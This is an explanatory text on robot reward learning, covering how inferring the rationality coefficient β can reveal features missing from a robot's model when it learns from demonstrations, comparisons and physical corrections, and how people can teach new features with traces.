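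The kitchen experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* has a different kind of wrongly shaped feature. A Franka arm carried a knife past a stove, and the feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop. Because the stove is large, the arm could pass close to its edge while still being far from the centre. A larger weight would push the arm farther from the centre, but the feature would match the distance people see only if its formula used the stove's outline.

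Two of Tien and colleagues' neural-network experiments show how much one feature can matter. When the researchers hid the amount of food in the mouth and on the floor, the feeding robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. In Itch Scratching, the network had the tool's position and force at the current and previous time steps, enough to work out whether the robot had scratched. The robot still failed to learn the scratching motion until the researchers added a feature that directly recorded a successful scratch. Performance then rose sharply.

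## Detecting a missing feature from demonstrations the model explains badly

A robot can use Bayes' rule to find which of its weightings best fits a demonstration, but the rule doesn't reveal when all of them fit badly. Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely weightings, and a demonstration has a probability of one in a billion under the first and one in a trillion under each of the others. Bayes' rule divides each number by the total, so the first weighting gets a probability of 99.8%. It would get the same probability if all three numbers were a million times larger.

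A demonstration's low probability does not by itself show that a feature is missing, because an arm can move in so many ways that any particular trajectory is improbable, even under the right reward. Bobu and colleagues instead infer β, which sets how closely the model expects people to follow the reward, together with the weights. If a demonstration looks nearly random under every weighting, β is low for all of them. They treat this as a sign that the hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning that no weighting of its features comes close to what the person wants.

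*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference on a simulated robot arm that helps its user steer. The robot's model included two goals, and the researchers moved the arm along the best path to a third. The ordinary probability of one of the modelled goals quickly rose to 1, so a robot relying on it would have taken control and headed for the wrong goal. β stayed low for both modelled goals, which would have left the user in full control.

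### How the algorithm works

The program first fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. The model's predictions depend only on β multiplied by the weights, so weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 2 give the same predictions as weights of (1.2, 1.6) with β = 1. Without a fixed length, any positive β would fit equally well with the weights rescaled to match.

Next, the program builds a grid of feature weightings and β values. Each of the robot's three features gets a raw weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rescaling these combinations to length 1 leaves 19 different weightings. Pairing them with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100 gives 171 combinations, all equally probable at the start. Bobu and colleagues could use a grid because the program runs after the demonstrations are over, but the grid roughly triples in size with each added feature.

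The probability of a demonstration ξ has a sum over all possible trajectories in its denominator. The program replaces it with a sum over 1,500 trajectories, which the researchers produced by drawing random weightings and optimising a trajectory for each:

P(ξ | w, β) = exp(β × w · Φ(ξ)) / (the sum of exp(β × w · Φ(ξ′)) over the 1,500 trajectories ξ′)

Bobu and colleagues' features measure quantities the robot should reduce, such as closeness to the laptop, so Φ here contains the negatives of their values. For each demonstration, the program multiplies the probability of every combination by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then finds the most probable β for each weighting. If this β is below a threshold for all 19 weightings, the program raises a flag. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or discard the input.

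For a given weighting, the best β makes the model's expected reward equal the demonstration's reward. Suppose the only alternatives have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A demonstration with a reward of 2.5 then gives β ≈ 0.83. A reward of 3 or more gives the largest β on the grid, and a reward below the average of 2 gives the smallest.

The best β therefore depends on which alternatives the demonstration is compared with. A demonstration with a reward of 1.5 gets the lowest β in this example, but adding two poor alternatives, with rewards of −1 and −2, raises its best β to 0.29. Bobu and colleagues optimised all 1,500 of their trajectories for features the robot already had, so a demonstration with some other purpose can easily score poorly by comparison. They acknowledge that this way of sampling has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice. *Choice Set Misspecification in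 Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens more generally when a robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. The error usually harms learning, and in the worst case the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

The grid also excludes negative weights, so every reward in it either penalises closeness to the laptop or ignores it. Someone who wanted the cup near the laptop could therefore get a low β even though the robot had the right feature.

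### β in the following-gap example

The same calculation works for comparisons, with two trajectories in the denominator instead of 1,500. In the earlier example, the person prefers a gap of 25 metres to both 5 and 50, and the car's only feature is g/50. With the length of the weight vector fixed at 1, the weight can only be 1 or −1. The best β is 0 for a weight of 1 and about 0.49 for a weight of −1, and even the latter predicts the person's choices only slightly better than coin flips.

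Once the peaked feature is added, putting all the weight on it with β = 5 makes the probability of the two answers about 0.95. Larger values of β bring this probability closer to 1, so the best β is the largest one the program allows.

A threshold of 1 would separate these two cases, but only because of the units. If the engineer had divided the gap by 5,000 instead of 50, the best β for the single feature would be 49, and the fit would be just as poor. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold from a few simulated demonstrations of the task.

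### Four tests with people's demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on the cup-carrying demonstrations that 12 people gave with the JACO arm. The robot had the same three features in every scenario: efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. They varied what they asked people to teach, and ran the method on single demonstrations and on all 12 together.

| What people tried to teach | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 |
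|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct weighting for 10 of the 12 | Correct weighting, with β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β under every weighting | Low β, with more certainty |
| The same, from a position where this often meant avoiding the laptop too | No | High β on avoiding the laptop for some, low β for others | Low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
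| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several weightings plausible | Correct weighting, with fairly high β |

The first two scenarios went as the researchers had predicted. When the robot had a feature for the laptop, most people's demonstrations pointed clearly to that feature. When people were protecting their clothes from spilled coffee, a goal that no feature measured, the program spread its probability almost evenly over the weightings and gave the most probability to the lowest values of β.

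In the laptop scenario, β peaked at 100 for one good demonstration but at only about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together. Two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop, and the program fits a single β to everyone. A β threshold of 3, for example, would accept the good demonstration and reject the group, although the robot had the right feature in both cases. The effect is also strong in the three-alternative example, where 12 demonstrations with a reward of 3 would push β to its maximum, but changing the reward of two of them to 1 would lower the best β to 1.2.

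In the third scenario, some people kept the cup away from their bodies by routes that also stayed well clear of the laptop. The program inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and for them β was low. In the fourth scenario, people lowered the cup gradually, although lowering it immediately would have satisfied the feature best. A single demonstration therefore gave an unclear result, but the 12 together identified the weighting that the researchers had in mind.

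These tests show that β can help detect missing features, but they don't provide an error rate. Bobu and colleagues judged the results by inspecting the distributions instead of applying one threshold to all four scenarios. They also told each person to concentrate on one feature at a time. Someone teaching a robot at home would care about several features at once, and a demonstration that reflected two known features and one missing feature could produce an intermediate β that is hard to interpret.

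### False assurance and false alarm

In the third scenario, β is high even though a feature is missing, so it gives false assurance. The robot would learn to avoid the laptop, which protects the person only while the laptop and the person are in the right positions. If someone moved the laptop to the other side of the table, the arm might pass close to the person to avoid the laptop.

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which β is low even though the robot already has the feature it needs. It could come from clumsy demonstrations, an unnatural feature formula or a preference that the grid excludes. The robot would then ignore useful teaching or ask for a feature it doesn't need. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that β cannot distinguish a misspecified set of rewards from a wrong model of how people choose. If people systematically deviate from their own preferences, β falls even when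 the feature list is complete.

High β also does not guarantee that the weights are right. If a teacher neglects the laptop, as in the example from Merker and colleagues, a reward that gives it no weight explains the demonstrations well. β can then be high even though the robot has learned the wrong reward with every feature it needs.

### Telling a careless teacher from a missing feature

Suppose each question in the following-gap example is asked ten times. When the robot has both features, the best β is about 3.0 for a person who chooses 25 metres nine times out of ten on each question, and 0.55 for a careless person who chooses it only six times out of ten. When the robot lacks the peaked feature, the best β for a perfectly consistent person is 0.49. This is so close to 0.55 that no threshold on β could reliably distinguish a missing feature from carelessness.

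Their answers are easy to tell apart, though. The robot with only g/50 predicts that the consistent person will choose 25 metres over 5 metres about 4.5 times in ten. The person does so every time, which has a probability of about 0.0003 under the fitted model. For the careless person, the model with both features predicts six choices in ten, which is exactly the observed rate.

Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check. They generate artificial data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed check offers limited guidance on how to build a better model. β has the same weakness, so in the gap example the engineer could not work out from either number that the missing feature should peak at 25 metres.

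Another approach is to measure the person's β in advance. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a known reward to follow, fit β to their responses, and use that β to learn an unknown reward. In simulated grid worlds, they used four calibration rewards with five responses to each. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the learned rewards were much better with the fitted β than with the common default of 1, and about as good as with the true β.

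An engineer could use this to look for missing features, though Ghosal and colleagues did not. If someone's β is 3 on tasks that the robot's features cover and 0.5 on a new task, carelessness is unlikely to explain the drop. The covered tasks would have to be about as hard to demonstrate as the new one, because the same person can teach some tasks more clearly than others. In Bobu and colleagues' study, the same people taught laptop avoidance much more clearly than closeness to the table.

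*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) goes further and says that β cannot be identified at all without a calibration reward. Fixing the length of the weights gives β a definite value, but that value combines how much a person cares about the gap with how consistently they answer, because doubling either has the same effect on their answers.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If someone mistakenly makes a choice that earns one unit of reward less than the best option, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most 0.37 when β = 1, but less than 0.00005 when β = 10. A program that assumes a high β therefore treats the mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. If the robot responds to an alarm by learning less, this is a reason to prefer false alarms to missed ones.

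An earlier test is less sensitive to carelessness. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that receives orders and fits a linear reward to them. The robot obeys its first ten orders and fits separate weights to each one. The maximum-likelihood weights for a single order make the ordered action the best one if any weights can. If the fitted weights often fail to do this, the robot concludes that it lacks features and keeps obeying. A mistaken order does not count against the features as long as some weights would favour it. When features were missing, the robot with this test earned more reward than the one without it. When no features were missing, the two did equally well.

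### Whether more varied input cures both errors

Bobu and colleagues propose addressing both errors by collecting more demonstrations, and more diverse ones. A wrong weighting may explain a few demonstrations by coincidence, but it is less likely to explain a large and varied set.

Varied questions guard against false assurance better than a large number of similar ones. Suppose the person who prefers a 25-metre gap is only asked to compare it with gaps of 5, 10 and 15 metres. A weight of 1 on g/50 explains every answer, so β goes to its maximum and the optimiser chooses 50 metres. A thousand more questions about short gaps would not change this, but a few about longer gaps would.

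It is hard to know what to vary, because a program that chooses questions by their feature values cannot target a feature it lacks. In the third cup-carrying scenario, the researchers knew that avoiding the body and avoiding the laptop overlapped because they had set up the scene. An engineer who doesn't know about such overlaps can still remove many of them by moving every object and person between demonstrations.

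More input also makes a justified alarm clearer. In the gap example with only g/50 and a weight of −1, the person's first two answers are 2.3 times as probable with β = 0.49 as with β = 5, which is far too weak to justify an alarm. If the person gives each answer ten times, the ratio grows to about 4,000, which is plenty.

Additional demonstrations have a less predictable effect on false alarms. If people make random mistakes, they help the program find the right weighting, though β may remain modest, as it did with the laptop. Shared habits do not average out. Combining all 12 table demonstrations raised β and removed the alarm, but the demonstrations supported the weighting that makes the robot drop the cup at once. It remained unclear whether the feature matched what people wanted.

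### How a richer hypothesis space hides a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues warn that misspecification becomes harder to detect when an engineer tries to avoid it by giving the robot many more features, because a large hypothesis space nearly always contains some reward that fits the data so far.

We can calculate the size of the effect for comparisons with a counting argument. Suppose a person's answers have nothing to do with the robot's features, and the feature differences in the questions have no special alignment. With four features, the chance that some weighting fits all the answers perfectly is 50% after eight comparisons and 1.8% after 16. With 20 features, it is still 100% after 16. Every perfect fit pushes β to its maximum, so the robot with 20 features would be completely confident in its model of the person, even though its features are unrelated to the person's answers.

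Milli and colleagues' test has a similar limit. Their simulated robot chooses among ten actions with random feature values. With two features, many actions lie inside the convex hull of these values, so no weights can make them best. With nine or more, every action is a corner of the hull and can be made best by some weights. If the true reward has ten features and the robot lacks one, any single order will be consistent with some weights, and only a combination of orders could reveal the missing feature.

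Milli and colleagues nevertheless recommend including too many features over too few. In their simulations, a robot with irrelevant features still learned the right reward eventually, while one with missing features could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Tien and colleagues found the opposite when they added raw simulator readings to good features. The kind of extra feature probably explains the difference. Milli and colleagues drew theirs at random, so the features had no connection with good behaviour, whereas contact force in Tien and colleagues' feeding task did have one.

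A longer list is therefore safer when the scenes vary enough to break such connections, but it requires more answers before a high β is informative.

### Later uses and rival methods

Zurek and colleagues adopted the threshold rule for their steering assistant. Their hypotheses are complete tasks, such as reaching a goal, and β for each task falls as the person's path gets worse for that task, measured per time step. They tested the rule with one known goal, one unknown goal and an unknown pouring task. β rose for the known goal. When the person's goal or task was unknown, β stayed low for every known task. After the robot had learned the new tasks from demonstrations, β rose for those as well. This test is easier than the one with the cup, because a path to a different place usually looks wrong soon, while two preferences about the same path can overlap throughout.

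*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) has the robot apply the same rule: when β is below the threshold, it stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach a new feature. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that low β can also mean that an existing feature fails in a new scene. Suppose a robot learned a feature while a vase stood on a laptop. If the laptop then moves without the vase, the robot cannot tell which object the feature should depend on. If it adds a new feature every time β is low, the list keeps growing, and so does the risk that some feature fits a demonstration by coincidence. Their method first tries to work out which objects the old feature depends on. The same problem can affect a hand-designed feature, such as the earlier one for distance to a stove.

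Joint inference of β has not become standard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations still require the designer to set β, and leaves inferring it to future work.

The closest recent use with comparisons is in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where each feature has its own β in each question. When the robot asks the person to concentrate on certain features, the program gives those features a standard β and sets β to zero for the rest. If the two trajectories have the same values for the named features, the answer has no effect on the weights. Because the program chooses each β instead of inferring it, the β values cannot reveal a missing feature. None of these studies tested the threshold rule on people's comparisons, although comparisons would be a convenient source of extra data. People in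 *Asking Smarter Questions* rated the physical demand of answering them at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for a separate group who had guided an arm by hand.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relies instead on what people say. It argues that demonstrations are a poor way to find out which features matter, because many feature lists can explain the same movement. A person watches the robot and comments, for example by telling it not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model then judges whether the existing features cover the comment and, if they don't, proposes a new one. It can also remove an irrelevant feature or broaden one that is too narrow, for example by changing "distance to the laptop" to "distance to all electronics". In simple navigation tasks, an older method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task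 required only an addition, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening.

A comment can identify the missing feature immediately, which β never does. But the person has to notice the problem and describe it. The language model's assessment of the feature list also doesn't depend on how well the list explains the person's demonstrations. In the third cup-carrying scenario, a person watching the arm avoid the laptop might see nothing to comment on until somebody moved the laptop.

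## Detecting a missing feature from physical corrections

When a robot arm does something wrong, a person can correct it by pushing it as it moves. Such a correction takes less effort than a full demonstration, but it contains less information, and the robot has to interpret it in about a second. Evaluating a grid of weightings and β values, as Bobu and colleagues did for demonstrations, is too slow for that, so they derived a faster estimate of β for corrections.

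### From a push to new weights

Robot arms that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring held it to its planned path. The arm gives way when pushed and returns to the path when released. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that a push often means the plan was wrong, so the robot should change its reward and make a new plan.

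The robot first plans the best path, ξ, under its current weights. It senses a push as a list of torques, one for each joint, and bends the planned path in the direction of the push:

ξ_D = ξ + μA⁻¹U

U is the push at the moment it happens and zero at every other time, μ sets how far the path bends, and A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring points. Suppose a path has seven points and a push moves the middle one 3 cm. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, the points on either side of it move 2 cm, the next two move 1 cm, and the two ends don't move.

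The program treats the bent path as the one the person wanted. It calculates the features of both paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

w_new = w + α(Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ))

The learning rate, α, sets the step size. This formula gives the weights that maximise w_new · (Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ)) − |w_new − w|² / (2α). The first term is how much more reward the bent path earns than the planned one, and the second penalises large changes to the weights. For example, if a downward push raises a feature for closeness to the table from 0.40 to 0.55 and α is 2, the weight on that feature rises by 0.30. The robot then plans again, so the rest of the movement can stay lower after a single push.

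In a study with ten people and a JACO arm, participants corrected a cup's tilt, its height above the table and its path over a laptop. The robot had the feature it needed for each task. Participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only yielded to them (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the robot that only yielded, but did not find it more predictable.

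### What happens when the feature is missing

The standard update treats every push as being about the robot's features. It changes the weight of any known feature that differs between the planned path and the corrected one, whatever the person was trying to fix.

In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm carries a tilted cup and a person pushes the cup upright. The robot's only relevant feature is distance to the table. Turning the cup also raises or lowers the hand, so the program changes the weight on table distance and the arm oscillates.

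Suppose three such pushes happen to change closeness to the table by 0.10, −0.15 and 0.12. With α = 2, the weight goes from 0 to 0.20, then to −0.10, then to 0.14. The arm replans after each update, moving lower, then higher, then lower again. None of these changes straightens the cup, so the person keeps pushing. The oscillation comes from the learned reward changing during the movement, so it can occur even if no single set of weights favours it.

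A missing feature can also cause a steady error. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person pushing a robot's arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also brings its hand closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower.

Oscillation alone does not prove that a feature is missing. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) describe an arm that swings between avoiding and approaching a pitcher because the person pushes too hard. If a weight is 0.3 below its true value, raising it by less than 0.6 brings it closer, but a bigger step leaves it further away. They train a neural network in advance to adjust the update so that more of the person's pushes bring the weights closer to the true ones. The training needs a guess about likely preferences, a model of how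 people push imperfectly, or both. It also assumes that some weighting of the robot's existing features is correct, so it cannot supply a missing one.

Pushes are ambiguous even when the feature list is complete. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a study with 12 people, this rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction than the standard update. It also learned more accurate weights when both the cup's height and tilt needed correcting (p < 0.0001), but when only the height was wrong, the learned path ended up further from the desired height (p < 0.001).

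This rule does not protect against a missing feature either, because it still picks one of the known features and applies the full change to that feature's weight.

### Estimating β from wasted effort

A complete model of a push would combine the effort it took with the reward of the bent path under every possible weighting of the features. Bobu and colleagues simplify this by assuming the person first decides which feature values they want, then uses as little effort as possible to get them. The program can then ignore the weights and check whether a smaller push would have changed the features by the same amount.

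Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest push that produces the same feature values. The squared size of a push, |u|², is the sum of its squared joint torques. Among pushes with the same feature values, the reward is the same and cancels out of the choice model, leaving only effort:

P(u) = exp(−βλ|u|²) / (the sum of exp(−βλ|u′|²) over all pushes u′ with those feature values)

Here λ sets how much the person minds effort. The sum covers a continuous range of pushes, so the program approximates it with a bell curve centred on u*. Apart from a factor that does not depend on β, the result is

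P(u) ≈ β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of torques in a push, or seven for the JACO arm. The logarithm of this expression has slope k/(2β) − λ(|u|² − |u*|²). Setting the slope to zero gives the most likely β:

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

The bracket in the denominator is the wasted effort. The more effort the push wastes, the lower β̂ is.

To simplify, suppose a push has only a downward and a sideways part, so k = 2, and let λ = 1. The robot's only feature is height above the table, which depends only on the downward part. The smallest push with the same effect on height is therefore the downward part alone.

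| Push | Downward part | Sideways part | Squared size of the actual push | Squared size of the smallest push | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 10 | 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| Inefficient | 3 | 10 | 109 | 9 | 0.01 |

The pushes are almost equally strong, but β̂ is 100 times lower for the second. Most of the second push's force did not affect the cup's height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

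β̂ depends on the amount of wasted effort, not its share of the push. If the person doubled both parts of the efficient push, its direction would stay the same but β̂ would fall from 1 to 0.25. A gentle push of 0.3 down and 1 sideways would give β̂ = 1, even though it points in the same direction as the inefficient push. Overrating gentle pushes does little harm because they barely change the features, but underrating hard ones is more serious because people may push hardest when a correction matters most to them.

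On the real arm, the program has to search for u* numerically, and a bad starting point can make the search fail. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting the search from no push. They also calculated β̂ separately for each feature, because people often change several features by accident.

### How β̂ scales the update

β̂ has no natural threshold, because doubling λ halves it. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare each new value with values from pushes whose purpose they know. They call a push well explained if the person meant to correct something the robot has a feature for. They fit one distribution to the β̂ values of well-explained pushes, p₁, and another to those of the rest, p₀. The choice of λ then stops mattering, as long as the robot keeps using the same one.

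Before seeing a push, the program gives it an even chance of being well explained. Bayes' rule then gives

P(well explained) = p₁(β̂) / (p₁(β̂) + p₀(β̂))

Suppose a β̂ of 1 is four times as common among well-explained pushes as among the others, and a β̂ of 0.01 is nine times as common among the others. The efficient push then has a 0.8 probability of being well explained, and the inefficient one a 0.1 probability.

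The new update multiplies the old one by a share, s, between 0 and 1:

w_new = w + α × s × (Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ))

When the push is certain to be well explained, s is 1 and the robot uses the standard update. When it is certain not to be, s is 0 and the weights don't change. In between, s also depends on how well the new feature values fit the robot's reward compared with random variation around the planned path. If they fit both equally well, s equals the probability that the push is well explained.

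In that case, if the efficient push would have raised the table weight by 0.30 under the standard update, the scaled update raises it by 0.24. The inefficient push has three-tenths of the downward force, so the standard update would raise the weight by 0.09 and the scaled one by 0.009. Ten such pushes would still add up to 0.09 under the scaled update. So if people's pushes for a missing feature all happen to lower the hand, the robot still learns the wrong thing, but more slowly.

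The engineer must also set the expected size of the random variation. If the setting is far too large or far too small, random variation becomes an implausible explanation for any push, so s approaches 1 and the robot learns from every push. Bobu and colleagues choose the setting using their labelled pushes and have no automatic method.

### Tests with recorded and live pushes

To collect the labelled pushes, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people who had not taken part in the demonstration experiment. Each person corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its tilt, with one push per run. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list, so the remaining features could explain the same push well in one calculation and poorly in another.

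β̂ was higher on average for well-explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For poorly explained pushes it stayed close to zero, while for well-explained ones it varied widely, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well people pushed. A high β̂ is therefore better evidence that the robot has the right feature than a low β̂ is that it lacks one, since a clumsy push can also score low. The poorly explained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so the standard update would have learned from them. The researchers do not report how often the method would classify a single push correctly.

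The researchers then tested the scaled update live, with 12 people correcting the JACO arm in four tasks. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the standard and scaled updates without knowing how either worked, and saw the faulty and desired paths before each task.

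Regret here is the difference in feature values between the desired path and the path the arm took. The researchers also measured the total distance the weights moved, which is large when they swing back and forth.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights | Less with the scaled update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

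Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

The scaled update prevents wrong learning but doesn't add the missing feature. If the robot has no feature for tilt, it stops changing its height in response to pushes on the cup, but it still carries the cup at an angle, so the person has to straighten it by hand every time.

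The results for missing features are fairly convincing, since the regret, the weights and the participants' impressions all agree. The results for present features are weaker evidence that the scaled update does no harm, because a study of 12 people could easily miss a small negative effect. The test was also favourable to the method, because height and tilt were both among the corrections used for calibration, and the objects and the person stayed in the same places. A robot in someone's home would encounter missing features that its calibration data never included.

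### What β̂ overlooks

Like the version for demonstrations, this estimate can be high even when a feature is missing. Suppose the robot has a feature for table distance but none for a lamp hanging above the arm. Someone who pushes the arm straight down to protect the lamp also lowers the cup efficiently, so β̂ is high and the robot learns to stay low even where there is no lamp. The estimate can also be low when no feature is missing. A person sitting beside the arm may be unable to lower it without also pulling it towards themselves, and this wasted effort lowers β̂.

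β̂ also says nothing about whether a feature has the right shape. Suppose someone wants a cup carried 25 cm above the table and the only feature is height. They push straight down when the cup is at 40 cm and straight up when it is at 10 cm. Both pushes are efficient, so β̂ is high both times, but they move the weight in opposite directions. The arm could oscillate just as it did with the tilted cup, and β̂ would give no warning. An engineer should therefore also watch for a weight that keeps changing sign.

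The shape of the reward does seem to matter for real corrections. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. One test was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. A weighted sum of features had an average error of 1.57, and a small neural network with the same features had an average error of 0.07, where zero is a perfect match. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned scores to control a robot, so this does not show that the network would have moved the arm better.

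The same work uses the timing of people's interventions, which β̂ ignores. Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that a person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they intervene. A program trained on this assumption predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about a second. In principle, a robot could use such predictions to notice that something is wrong before anyone pushes it.

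### Choosing a response to low confidence

Bobu and colleagues describe several things a robot could do with a push it cannot explain. The simplest is to ignore it, which they suggest for a robot working near someone who occasionally corrects it. The arm still gives way, and the task continues without interruption. But the person gets no sign that the robot has failed to understand. They may push harder in the same direction, which wastes more effort and gives an even lower β̂. An engineer should at least have the robot record the pushes it ignores, since a cluster of them at one point in a task suggests which feature is missing.

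The robot can also plan under uncertainty by choosing the path with the best average reward over all the weightings that remain plausible. If no weighting explains the push, the weightings' probabilities don't change, and the robot makes the same plan as if it had ignored the person. Bobu and colleagues also suggest multiplying each weighting's reward by its β, so that the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it is most sure about. They did not test this in their user study.

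Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, extended this kind of planning with a Kalman filter that tracks how uncertain the robot is about each weight. If a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop and the push also moves it away from a nearby table, the robot becomes confident that it should avoid the laptop but remains unsure about the table. It can then start the next movement from a position where a correction would show whether it should avoid the table too. If nobody is available to correct it, it can avoid both.

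This caution covers only the features on the robot's list. For a given scene, the filter's uncertainty after a correction is the same whatever the person does, so a push that no feature explains leaves the robot as confident as one that the features explain perfectly. Planning under uncertainty therefore helps when the weights are unsettled, but detecting a missing feature also requires something like β̂.

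The robot could also switch to a richer model when β̂ stays low, which Bobu and colleagues leave to future work. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use a richer model from the start. Without a feature list, they train a neural network to score the person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of the same movements. A single push would give such a network very little information, because one correction is compatible with a huge number of possible missing features. Bobu and colleagues gave this ambiguity as a reason for caution in 2018.

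Of these responses, only stopping to ask can quickly show what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues suggest it for tasks that a person and a robot do together, such as carrying an object. If the person says they were lowering the cup, the push was clumsy, but if they say they were straightening it, the list is missing a feature. Each question interrupts the task, so it makes sense for the robot to wait for several unexplained pushes before asking, unless a mistake would be dangerous.

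When a feature is missing, the robot can only say that it did not understand, then ask for a description or for movements that teach the feature. It cannot ask about the feature by name, as Merker and colleagues' robot does with features already on its list.

The robot could also let the person change the scene instead of pushing the arm. In Ngui and colleagues' method, the robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in extended reality until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the arm's movement stays fixed, only the moved objects can explain why the motion became acceptable. In one test, the arm was supposed to avoid a laptop that had a cup next to it. None of the models they tried learned from movements of the arm that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned a feature close to the correct one. The researchers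 supplied all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. The method also would not help with the tilted cup, because the problem there is how the arm holds the cup, not where objects are placed.

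## Having the person teach the missing feature

A low β̂ can be a sign that a feature is missing, but it doesn't identify which one. The person who pushed the arm usually knows what they were trying to fix, so the robot can ask them. They can answer by moving the arm to show how the feature varies, or by describing the problem in words. Either way, the reward is still a weighted sum, with one more term.

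### Showing a feature by moving the arm

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* introduced the feature trace, a movement from a state where a feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights, because repeating the same trace teaches the robot little more. To teach a cup's tilt, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.

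Unlike a demonstration of how to do the task, a trace includes many states that a good trajectory avoids, such as positions directly above the laptop. Demonstrations contain few of these states, so they provide little information about how bad each one is.

A person giving a trace only has to put states in order, without assigning them numbers. Each state should have a feature value at least as high as that of every later state. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, recorded traces with an average of 31 states. A trace of that length gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650.

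A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns the feature, φ, from these pairs. Its input is the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ in the same trace, the model is

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training adjusts the network to make this probability high for every pair. The formula is the same as in the choice model for comparisons, except that it uses the values of one feature instead of whole rewards.

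Both states in each ordered pair come from the same trace, so the network could give each trace its own scale. To prevent this, the program also pairs the starting states of different traces, and their final states, and trains the network to predict a probability of 0.5 for each pair. Ten traces give only 90 of these pairs, so the researchers repeat each one five times and multiply its contribution to the training loss by ten.

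Some features have no simple path from their highest value to their lowest. For example, one of the researchers' features penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. A trace that starts between the objects starts at an intermediate value, so the person can label that point with a percentage.

### Adding the feature to the reward

The program rescales the network's output using the highest and lowest values in the training data. This puts the new feature on a standard scale, so its weight shows how much it matters relative to the others. The program then adds the feature to the list with a weight of zero.

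Next, the program returns to the unexplained push and applies the usual update, changing only the new feature's weight. If the push lowered closeness to the laptop, the weight becomes negative and the robot plans a path that stays further away. The push therefore determines whether the robot seeks or avoids the feature that the traces define.

Bobu and colleagues also tested a version in which the robot starts with no features. The person teaches each feature with traces, then demonstrates the task a few times. The program learns all the weights from these demonstrations.

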